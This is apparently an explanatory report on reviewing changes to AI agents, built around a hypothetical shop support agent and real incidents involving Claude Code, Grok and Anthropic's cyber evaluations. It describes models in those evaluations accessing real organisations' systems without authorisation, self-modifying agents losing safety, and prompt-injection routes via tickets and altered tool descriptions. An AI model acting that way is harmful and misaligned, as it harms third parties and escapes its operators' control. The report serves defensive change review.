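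A similar doubt applies to an edit to Claude Code's instructions. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April 2026, the company added a line to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in results. Later, while investigating users' complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the instructions.

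Removing a line shows what it does in the presence of all the others. To find out whether the harm needs the combination, someone also has to test the line without the other changes. Suppose that a coding test gives 80 points with neither the line nor the other changes, 80 with only the other changes, and 77 with both. If the line alone also gives 77, it is simply a bad line. If the line alone gives 80, the loss comes only from the combination. Writing *Q* for the score, the effect of the combination is

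*Q*(both) − *Q*(line only) − *Q*(others only) + *Q*(neither),

which is 0 in the first case and −3 in the second. The drop that Anthropic published is compatible with either.

Users' complaints that spring also stemmed from a change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The change worked as designed, and a message in the program explained it, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most users stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. The problem was Anthropic's misjudgment of which trade-off its users would prefer, not a bug or a combination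 hazard.

These three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Unrelated changes can therefore make each other harder to diagnose, even without adding to each other's harm.

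### Changes that went round the review

Grok, a chatbot developed by xAI, replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new instruction directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how Grok then began to discuss claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary.

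The fault was easy to notice because Grok's replies are public. Platformer reports that the faulty replies stopped within a few hours, and that xAI gave no explanation for more than a day. The company had a review process for edits to Grok's instructions, but whoever made this edit circumvented it, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February. A better review process would have made no difference unless xAI also stopped people from editing the live instructions without review. The company promised extra checks on its employees' edits and began publishing the instructions on GitHub.

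Two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok chatbot, and the update added old instructions that the company had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI later identified as responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to keep its replies engaging. Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and switched the chatbot off after the update had been live for 16 hours.

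xAI described its usual tests, which cover the model and then the whole chatbot with its instructions and tools, but did not say whether this update had gone through them. A reviewer who read only edits to the instructions would have missed it, because it was a change to other code.

The restored instructions did the most damage in combination with what strangers wrote. An instruction to match the tone of a thread is harmless when people are discussing football, but it led Grok to join in when a thread was full of hate speech. The courier tool is similar, because it is safe until somebody writes a malicious ticket. But xAI had restored the instructions by accident, through a coding error.

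xAI's account may also be incomplete. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found in the GitHub logs that xAI removed another line on the night it switched Grok off. This one was new, and told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect speech. If it contributed, then part of the harm came from an instruction that xAI had added deliberately.

Anthropic's failure in 2026 involved a setting that nobody had checked. The company tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks by having them search a fictional network for hidden information. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied some of the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding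 with Irregular. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

The rest of the configuration made the open connection dangerous. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse because the exercise was meant to measure what they could do without them. The instructions set no limits on where to search and included a false statement that gave the models reason to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise. A control system at Milford Haven similarly misled Texaco's operators by showing a closed valve as open.

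The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began, or watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

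A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants that configuration verified before every evaluation. It also asks evaluators to word boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be wrong. Its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs tests, contained other misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside.

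Anthropic thinks the configuration was only partly to blame, because the models also explained away evidence that the systems were real and were too willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the same models took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Closing the connection would have prevented the three incidents, but would not have changed how the models behave when they have access.

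### How many were combination hazards

The table sorts the eight cases by the kind of failure that explains most of the harm. The times run from release, or from the first known incident, until the company reversed the change or stopped the activity.

| Case | Time until reversal | Main kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's pattern file | 78 minutes | Single fault, dormant since February |
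| Claude Code, dropped reasoning | 15 days | Single fault |
| Claude Code, default effort | 34 days | Misjudged trade-off |
| Claude Code, length limits | 4 days | Combination or single bad line |
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days | Probable combination |
| Grok, May 2025 | A few hours | Went round the review |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Single fault, made worse by users' posts |
| Anthropic's evaluations | About 3 months | Wrong setting that nobody checked |

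Of the eight cases, only the GPT-4o update is mainly a combination hazard, and that classification depends on OpenAI's early assessment. The length limits may be a second such hazard. None of the eight involved a new tool that completed a route for private data to leave, as the courier tool does.

The number of these failures that count as combination hazards depends on how strictly the term is defined. Nearly every failure needs more than one thing to go wrong, so a definition that required only that would include almost all of them and be useless. A stricter test is whether each part was acceptable by itself. The CrowdStrike and Anthropic failures probably don't meet this test, because an engineer could have found CrowdStrike's defect by comparing the code with its own definitions file, and Anthropic's open connection by comparing the environment with its description in the instructions.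 The GPT-4o update may meet it, because OpenAI has not identified any single change that was defective.

Eight cases are too few to estimate how common combination hazards are, and they are not a random sample. Most became public because customers or users could see that something was wrong. A leak through the courier's tracking page would leave the shop's service working normally, and the customer whose address leaked might never find out. Anthropic's three incidents were found only because the company looked for them, so other failures without obvious symptoms may well have gone unnoticed. The companies may also favour explanations that make them look less at fault, such as a combination of causes or one person's unauthorised edit. The better evidence for combination hazards in agents still comes from security researchers, such as the attacks that Willison lists, and most of it comes from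 demonstrations.

A reviewer who looked only for dangerous combinations of capabilities would have missed most of these failures, which is a reason for the shop not to put all its effort into checking combinations. If anyone on the staff can edit the support agent's live instructions without approval, the shop should probably fix that first, because the fix takes little work and every later check depends on it.

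## Recording what the agent can do before and after a change

To review the courier tool, the shop needs a written account of what its support agent can do now. Few agents have one. Dutta and Moharir point out that the settings that determine an agent's authority are spread across prompt templates, tool registries, credential scopes, memory settings and other places. A reviewer who has to collect them again for every request will probably miss some and can't tell which have changed since the last review.

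The shop can avoid this by keeping the approved configuration, the baseline, in a single file. The engineer proposing a change writes a second file describing the agent as it would be after the change.

### What the record contains

This is a shortened version of the support agent's record.

| Field | Approved baseline | With the courier tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Current text | Adds "post an update when a delivery is late" |
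| Tools and descriptions | Read ticket, look up customer, save draft | Adds "post update", with a description written by the courier |
| Data reached | Tickets, all customer records | No change |
| Where text can go | Drafts, which staff read | Adds the tracking page, which customers read |
| Credential scope | Read-only on the customer database | Adds a key that can post notes on any of the shop's orders |
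| Autonomy | Up to 10 steps per ticket | No change |
| Approval gates | Staff send every reply | Staff send every reply; none for courier notes |
| Memory | Notes end with the ticket | No change |
| Logging | Time and inputs of every tool call | Same, including courier calls |
| Other agents | None | None |
| Model version | One dated version | No change |

If the record listed only tool names, the change would add one harmless-looking line. The rows for destinations and approval gates show the problem, as long as the engineer fills in the approval gate for each tool, even if the entry is "none".

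Data reached and credential scope need separate rows because a credential often allows more than the tool uses. The look-up tool may fetch one customer's record at a time with a password that gives access to the whole database. If someone edits the tool or gives the same password to another tool, the agent could then reach the other records.

The record should include the full text of the instructions and the tool descriptions, because the model reads both. It can also include a hash of each text, which is a short string of characters that software calculates from the text. Changing even a comma changes the hash, so software can spot an edit immediately, but a reviewer needs the text to judge whether the edit matters. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches an entry for a file-management tool that lists its name, version, hash, permissions,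 signature and last audit date. The format is only a concept, without software to produce it.

Software can list every difference between the two files, and the reviewer can match each one to the request. A difference that nobody asked for may be a mistake, such as a courier key that can also cancel deliveries because that was the default setting. Once the change is live, the shop should also compare the running agent with the approved file, because what is installed can differ from the plan, as at Flixborough, where the pipe lacked the supports shown in the sketch.

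### AgentRiskBOM

AgentRiskBOM is the most detailed format of this kind among recent proposals. Its name comes from the software bill of materials, a list of the packages inside a program. Such a list may reveal that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. Dutta and Moharir therefore record an agent's authority in ten groups of fields:

- **Identity:** owner, purpose, version, environment and importance to the business.
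- **Model:** provider, name, version and hosting.
- **Prompts:** hashes of the instructions, control over edits, trusted sources of input, and defences against prompt injection.
- **Tools:** source, description, permissions, side effects and risk tier.
- **Memory and data:** sources the agent searches, their sensitivity, and how long it keeps data.
- **Orchestration:** maximum number of steps, sandboxing, and access to code, browsers and networks.
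- **Autonomy:** level of autonomy, highest tool tier, approval gates and emergency stop.
- **Other agents:** delegation, shared memory and trust between agents.
- **Audit:** logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and memory writes.
- **Provenance:** origin of the record, code version, time and signature.

An organisation can store a hash of a confidential prompt instead of its text. It can also mark a field as unknown or not applicable. Marking a field as unknown is useful because the reviewer then knows what to find out before approving the change.

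The software calculates a risk score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy level, highest tool-risk tier, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence and governance weakness. Governance weakness rises if, for example, high-risk tools have no approval gate, logging is missing or credentials are too broad. When Dutta and Moharir scored the same agents with a second formula, the two rankings were similar (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the formulas agreed on labels such as "moderate" and "high" only 46% of the time. They recommend using the score to sort agents and notice changes, not to certify an agent as safe. The score can also miss an added tool, because the tool-risk input changes only if the new tool is in a higher tier than any the agent already has.

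The version comparison is more useful for change review. It lists additions and changes field by field, and suggested safeguards come from a separate set of rules. For external communication, the suggested safeguards are approval before sending and a list of permitted web domains, similar to the conditions the shop considered for its courier tool.

To test the comparison, Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agents Aider and OpenHands, and applied up to three random changes to each record, such as removing an approval gate. The software found all 33 changes and classified each correctly.

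This was a good check that the software works, but an easy one, because the researchers edited the same fields that the software compares. They did not alter a running agent and see whether anyone updated its record. If an engineer widens a permission without declaring it, the old and new records are identical, so the comparison finds nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations and claim only that it detects changes in declared authority.

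Logs could help an organisation check those declarations, but many agents appear to keep too few. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 on a scale of how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, and agents that search document collections averaged 21.0.

### When the supplier changes the model

Some changes reach the agent without anyone at the shop proposing them. The simplest case is a model name that the supplier can point to a different model. For example, OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to a model currently used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved the name to a new version on 24 June and again on 7 October. Both times it recommended other models for production use. A shop that used "chat-latest" would have had a different model after each update without changing its own settings.

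The usual protection against unannounced model changes is version pinning, which means requesting one dated version by name. But pinned versions expire. *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that several dated versions of GPT-5 will shut down on 10 December 2026. Pinning still helps because the shop knows the deadline and can review the change beforehand.

Even when an agent's configuration pins a model by name, the service behind that name can change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a service can stay fast and available while its supplier changes the model's weights, numerical precision, software or hardware. Their Stability Monitor regularly sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the spread of answers over time. It checks whether two batches of answers differ with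 a permutation test, which pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split differs as much as the real one did. If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. In controlled trials, the monitor detected changes in model version, precision and software.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used a cheaper method, which requests a single token (a word or part of one) and the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 services. They could not confirm these changes, though one provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes involved models whose weights are public, so some providers may have changed how they ran a model rather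 than the model itself.

A shift detected by either method is a reason to run the tests on the shop's agent again, but neither method can show whether the agent has become less safe.

### When an outside server changes a tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent connect to tool servers run by other organisations. The server supplies each tool's description, so the courier can edit text that the shop's model will treat much like an instruction. Someone at the courier might add "include the recipient's phone number, so that the driver can call". This would be sensible if only the driver saw the note, but the note appears on the tracking page, and the agent can look up the number, so it could reveal the number there.

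*ETDI* (2025) describes a malicious wallpaper tool that behaves well until the user approves it, then starts uploading financial documents. The agent's software typically doesn't detect the change because it approves tools by name and doesn't recheck their full definitions. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in way to verify that an approved tool is unchanged. The paper recommends storing hashes of approved definitions, pinning servers to audited versions, and asking for approval again when a version changes.

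Two studies measured how often public listings of these servers change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 40.6% had kept the same identifiers despite a rewritten description or another change in meaning or destination, and 4.2% had moved to a different web host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. A scan of source code from 14,353 servers found no tool descriptions with overt hidden instructions, so overt attacks of this kind appear to be rare.

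Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed all active servers for 89 days, including those with only one version, and found less change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that change most often would have caught about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and rechecking the whole list periodically. Both studies cover only registry listings. The registry does not store the tool descriptions that servers send to agents, so an organisation has to fetch and hash those itself.

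A hash of a tool's description can't show whether the tool's behavior has changed. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though their version numbers were pinned, three of them after a reinstall of the same version. According to *MCP-38*, this can happen when a server loads part of its code from elsewhere while it runs.

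Chen and colleagues detect such changes by replaying test calls. On approving a tool, the organisation saves a set of valid inputs with the tool's responses, ignoring parts such as timestamps that always vary. Later, software sends a random selection of the same inputs and compares the answers. If the altered tool responds differently to a share *φ* of inputs, then *m* independent random calls will catch it with probability

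1 − (1 − *φ*)^*m*.

If a tool's output has changed for 15% of inputs, eight calls have a 73% chance of detecting the change, which matches the rate measured on a live tool. If the output has changed for one input in a thousand, the chance is below 1%. These checks also miss a tool that sends a copy of the data to an attacker but still returns the right answer. In a trial with an agent whose tools had been replaced, the checks reduced the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9.

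The shop would need a test version of the courier's service for this, since replaying calls to the real one would put invented notes on real parcels.

### When a credential gains new rights

A credential can gain access to more services without anyone editing it. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon describes keys that website owners used to show Google maps. Google had told developers that these keys were not secret, so many sites had them in their public code. If a colleague later enabled Gemini, Google's AI service, in the same cloud project, an existing unrestricted key could start to work for Gemini too, with no warning from Google. Anyone who copied the key from the website could then read files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini, or run up the owner's bill.

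Leon, of the security company Truffle Security, found 2,863 such keys, including some of Google's own, in a public archive of web pages. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug a week later. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, Gemini now rejects unrestricted keys, and Google planned for Gemini to stop accepting any keys of the old type by September 2026.

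Google has dealt with this case, but cloud providers also widen permissions as part of normal service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that when it updates one of its ready-made permission policies, the change applies to every account identity that uses the policy. AWS is most likely to make these updates when it launches a new service. It recommends that customers write their own, narrower policies.

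The shop needs to ask the provider regularly what each credential can reach and compare the answer with the record. Hashing the key would not help, because the key stays the same when its access changes. The shop can also use the agent's credential to try a few actions that should fail, such as editing a record in a test database.

### When the agent changes itself

Some agents write notes for their own later use or build new tools as they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects safety. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and wrote notes summarising what it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

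In another experiment, closer to the support agent's situation, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that, shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. Ten questions are a small sample, but the experiment shows how one ticket could affect the way an agent treats later customers.

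Shao and colleagues also gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to build a tool, and the second was a similar job with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Each pair targeted a known weakness, so these rates don't describe everyday use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results. Agents did worse with other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects, the most cautious of six models refused to turn the project into a tool only 7.28% of the time.

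Simple fixes helped but did not solve the problem. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Asking the most cautious model to check a project's safety raised its refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The shop can prevent its agent from making tools by denying it permission to install or edit them, which is more reliable than instructing it not to. Memory is harder to control because it changes during normal use, so a new hash after each ticket would not be informative. The record can instead specify what the agent may remember, such as facts about the customer whose ticket is open. If the shop later wants the agent to keep general lessons, such as when to offer a refund, staff can approve each lesson before the agent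 uses it, as they would an edit to the instructions.

### Comparing the running agent with its record

None of these changes updates the record, so the shop has to compare the record with the running agent regularly. *KYA* (2026) describes software that does part of this. The software hashes 18 configuration fields, including the instructions, tools, model and access level, and keeps a history that nobody can overwrite. It also logs how people supervise each run and flags an agent when this differs from its declared oversight. This would catch a support agent that is supposed to wait for staff but sends replies by itself when nobody responds within an hour. The software does not cover changes in the supplier's model, the tools' environment or the documents that an agent searches, so the shop would still need fixed prompts and test calls.

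Comparing hashes takes little computation, so the software can do it every time the agent starts and block any tool whose description has changed. Fixed prompts and test calls could run nightly. The organization should list each credential's rights periodically and whenever someone enables a new service in the same cloud account. The agent must not be able to edit the record or the program that does the checking.

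If a check finds a difference between the record and the running agent, the shop can switch off the affected tool and review the difference as it would a requested change. Updating the record to match the agent instead would approve the change without a review.

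## Deciding how much review a change needs

Organisations sort changes into levels of review, so that a corrected spelling mistake can go out in minutes while a change that might expose private data waits for someone to study it. If every edit to the support agent needed a meeting, staff would soon stop reporting their edits, but if no edits were reviewed, nobody would look at the courier tool before customers' tickets reached it. The sorting has to be quick because it happens before anyone has studied the change. It also has to be roughly right, because a change placed at too low a level skips checks that could have caught a problem.

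### Amazon's three tiers

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which is part of Amazon's advice to customers who run agents on its cloud, has three tiers. ("SME" here means subject-matter expert.)

| Tier | Examples | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor changes to prompt wording, adjustments to logging, and similar edits that can't materially alter behaviour | Automated checks |
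| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, structural changes to prompts, adjusted model parameters | Automated checks and review by a colleague |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, model changes, modified guardrails | Automated checks and approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

AWS recommends running the automated checks before any person reviews a change. These checks include minimum evaluation scores, tests that earlier behaviour still works, security scans and performance benchmarks. A change that fails goes back to its author without taking up a reviewer's time. AWS also advises organisations to write down the criteria a change must meet, since approvers make inconsistent decisions when they haven't agreed on them.

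Approvers are sometimes away. AWS warns that if a change waits for days, people may drop it or bypass the process. It suggests passing the change to a backup approver or, if the change is low-risk, approving it automatically. Automatic approval is reasonable as long as the change really is low-risk.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* includes people from outside the engineering team in change management. It classifies each change by technical scope (prompt, tool, model or architecture) and by business impact, which ranges from none to an effect on legal compliance. The two ratings determine who approves the change, how much documentation it needs and how rigorously to test it. For example, a rewording with no business impact goes through quickly, while a new tool with compliance implications gets the full review.

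Business staff could help review the courier tool. The engineer who connects it knows the courier's web address, but someone in customer service is more likely to know that customers can read the notes on the tracking page.

AWS gives no figures for how often its tiers catch a harmful change, or how often a change ends up in the wrong one.

### The tiers applied to the support agent

The courier tool is a new tool integration, so it goes into Tier 2, where a colleague reviews it and probably finds nothing wrong. The tier depends on the type of change, not on whether the tool completes a route for private data to leave. A new category of tool would go into Tier 3, but AWS does not define "category". The shop could count the courier tool as a new category because it is the shop's first tool that sends anything outside. If the shop grouped its tools by business function, however, it might put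 the courier tool under "order handling" with the customer look-up, and the change would stay in Tier 2.

The rating for business impact has a similar weakness. A leak of customers' addresses would affect compliance, but the engineer filling in the form can account for that only if they foresee the leak. Otherwise the tool looks like a minor adjustment that saves customers from writing in.

Dutta and Moharir count disabled logging as authority drift, which seems a better classification than Tier 1. Changes to logging go into Tier 1 because an agent behaves the same with or without logs, which fits AWS's description of edits that can't materially alter behaviour. But if the software stops keeping the inputs to each tool, the shop loses the text of every courier note. If a customer then complains that a stranger knows her address, nobody can find out which note revealed it or how many other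 customers were affected.

None of the tiers covers a change that widens a permission. Giving the look-up tool write access doesn't add a tool or change the instructions or the model, so an engineer in a hurry could think of it as a minor setting.

Some edits to an agent's instructions fit two tiers. Replacing "ask staff before offering a refund" with "offer a refund where it seems fair" is both a minor change in wording (Tier 1) and an increase in autonomy (Tier 3). The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much review it needs, as Anthropic found when it added one line about word limits to Claude Code's instructions.

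AWS leaves each organisation to define its own criteria, so the shop could add permissions to Tier 3 and move reductions in logging from Tier 1 to a higher tier. That would fix these examples, but a new tool of an ordinary type could still be dangerous in combination with what the agent already has.

### What counts as a like-for-like replacement

The lowest level of review is none at all. Chemical plants exempt a replacement in kind, one that satisfies the existing design specification, and the shop would benefit from a similar exemption for routine upkeep. It first needs a specification to compare the replacement with. The tool's name and description are not enough. The specification has to cover what the tool may read, what it may alter and where it may send anything. For the look-up tool, it might be:

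- **Reads:** the name, contact details and orders of one customer per call.
- **Alters:** nothing.
- **Sends:** the result to the model, and nothing to any other address.

Suppose an engineer replaces the software library that connects this tool to the database. The change is a replacement in kind if the new library keeps to the specification, but not if it also sends its maker error reports containing customers' names. A specification that covered only reading and altering data would have allowed those reports. The shop should enforce the specification with credentials and network rules where possible, so that it can test whether a replacement complies without trusting the maker's description.

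Guidance for nuclear plants puts similar limits on what counts as maintenance. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, connecting new equipment to a safety bus, an electrical supply for safety equipment, does not qualify. The supply stays the same, but more equipment now depends on it. The equivalent for the shop would be giving the look-up tool's password to a second tool, and that change needs a review.

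A new model version rarely qualifies, because nobody has a complete specification of how the old one behaves. The shop could specify which languages the model handles and the longest ticket it can read, but not how it should respond to every possible ticket.

Limits built into tools and permissions apply no matter which model the agent uses, so the more the shop relies on them for safety, the less it has to re-examine when the model changes.

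### How American nuclear plants decide

Nuclear plants can't ask their regulator for permission to make every small change, such as moving a cable. US plants decide which changes need permission under section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59), published in the code's online edition, eCFR, as *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*. The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its procedures and includes the analyses showing that its safety equipment will work. The plant's operator compares each proposed change with this report in three steps.

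The first step is screening. A modification counts as a "change" only if it affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting an office affects none of these, so it needs no further review. A new procedure that gives operators less time to close a valve does count as a change, because the safety report may assume a certain response time.

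Next, the operator checks whether the change requires an amendment to the technical specifications, which are part of the plant's licence. If it does, the operator needs the NRC's approval.

Finally, the operator goes through eight criteria. The plant must obtain a licence amendment before making the change if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers, or in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
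- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the report used.

If none of these applies, the plant can make the change without asking the NRC first. It must keep a written evaluation of why the change needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

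The phrase "more than a minimal increase" dates from a revision in the late 1990s. The earlier test was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", a term the NRC's staff proposed to delete (NRC, 1999). The commissioners told the staff to allow minimal increases in probability or consequences, where minimal meant greater than negligible, according to another NRC paper (1999).

For consequences, the staff proposed a number. An increase would be minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit, with a further guideline for each type of accident that could be stricter. Suppose that the calculated radiation dose from some accident is 5 units and the limit is 25. The gap is 20, so one change may raise the dose by 2, to 7. The safety report then includes that change, and the next one starts from a gap of 18. If each change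 uses its full allowance and no stricter guideline applies, the dose after *n* changes is

25 − 20 × 0.9^*n*.

It never reaches the limit, but after ten changes it is about 18. In 1999 an advisory committee told the NRC that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, though the staff and the industry both agreed with the figure. The committee also raised the issue of managing incremental changes.

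In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting plants use probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is minimal, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. This method estimates how often failures would lead to outcomes such as damage to the reactor core. It would be optional and would supplement the existing analysis. The NRC's chairman aimed to have the commissioners review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

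The shop can't use the criteria about frequency, because it has no good estimate of how often its agent will follow an instruction that a stranger has planted in a ticket. Any estimate would soon be out of date, since attackers switch to new methods when they find ones that work.

The criterion about a different type of accident is more useful, because the shop can apply it with only a list of the harms it has already considered. Before the courier tool, that list might have included a wrong refund offer and a private detail in a draft that a tired staff member misses. A leak through the tracking page would be new, so the courier tool would need a full review however unlikely the leak seemed.

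The written evaluation is also worth copying. If the person who classifies a change as minor has to give a reason in a sentence or two, someone else can later check whether the reason was sound.

### Questions about the resulting agent

The nuclear criteria apply to the plant as it would be after the change. A small modification can therefore need approval, and a large one may not. The shop could sort changes to its agent in the same way, with six questions that compare the resulting agent with the baseline:

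1. Can the agent read anything new, or text from anyone new?
2. Can it alter anything new?
3. Can its text or data reach anyone new?
4. Can it do anything without a person's approval that used to need it, or get round an approval gate?
5. Would a mistake be harder to notice, investigate or undo?
6. Could the model choose differently among the actions it already has?

If every answer is no, the change needs only automated checks and a written reason. If only the answer to question 6 is yes, a colleague reviews the change and the shop tests how the agent behaves. If any of the first five answers is yes, the whole configuration needs a review. "Don't know" counts as yes, because otherwise the people who know least about a change would get it approved most easily.

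Software can help answer the first four questions by comparing the two files that describe the agent before and after the change. Someone other than the proposer should check the answers.

The table applies the questions to three changes. The first replaces the instruction to ask staff before offering a refund. The second gives the look-up tool write access so the agent can update addresses when customers move. The third moves the agent to the vendor's next model because the vendor is retiring the old one.

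| Question | Refund instruction | Write access to records | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads more? | No | No | No |
| 2. Alters more? | No | Yes, every customer's record | No |
| 3. Reaches more people? | No | Yes, anyone who uses the records | No |
| 4. Less approval? | No, while staff read every reply | Yes, nobody reads the edits | No |
| 5. Harder to notice or undo? | No | Yes, unless the database keeps the old values | Yes, the old version will be gone |
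| 6. Chooses differently? | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

**The refund instruction** needs a colleague's review and some tests. Staff still read each draft reply and can delete an offer that is too generous, so they should know that more drafts will contain such offers. If the shop already let the agent send replies to simple tickets by itself, the answer to question 4 would be yes, because the agent could promise a refund that nobody had approved, and the same edit would need a full review.

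Granting **write access** takes one word in a settings file, but the change needs a full review. A thief could write a ticket asking the agent to change another customer's delivery address. If the agent complied, the warehouse would send that customer's next parcel to the thief. The approval gate would not prevent this, because it covers replies and the agent can edit the address without sending a reply. The reviewer might suggest a narrower permission that lets the tool edit only the address of the customer whose ticket is open, and only after that customer confirms the change by email.

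**The model update** also needs a full review, though it changes only one line in the files. Approvers can't learn much from that line, so most of the work is testing. The reviewer can prepare by listing each safeguard that depends on the model obeying an instruction, such as the £50 limit on refunds, because a new model might weaken these. If the old version were still available, the shop could undo the change, and the answer would be yes only for question 6. AWS would put the update in Tier 3 either way, which is safer for an agent that relies heavily on its instructions.

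For the courier tool, the answer to questions 3 and 4 is yes, and for cutting the logs, the answer to question 5 is yes. For a new greeting in the agent's replies, the answer to the first five questions is no. Any rewording could affect a model's choices, so the shop has to use judgement with question 6. It might answer no when an edit changes only tone or spelling and the automated checks find no difference.

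These questions are untested. To test them, the shop could occasionally give a full review to a change it had sorted as minor and see whether the reviewers find any problems.

### Pre-approved and urgent changes

IT departments often sort changes by urgency and by whether someone has already approved the same kind of change. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, has three classes. A standard change, such as resetting a password by a set procedure, is routine, low-risk and authorised in advance. A normal change needs assessment and approval each time. An emergency change, such as one to end an outage, has to happen as soon as possible and follows a faster process.

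Standard changes would suit the shop. If the courier tool offers five set phrases, the shop could decide once that customer service may add others without further review, provided that each is fixed text with no blanks for the model to fill in.

But an approval given in advance is based on what the agent could do at the time. Suppose the shop lets any member of staff add articles to a collection that the agent searches for answers. That is fine while the agent only drafts replies. Once it can issue refunds, a carelessly or maliciously written article could cost the shop money. The shop should review its list of standard changes whenever the agent gains a new ability.

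The emergency class suits changes that restrict the agent, such as switching off a tool.
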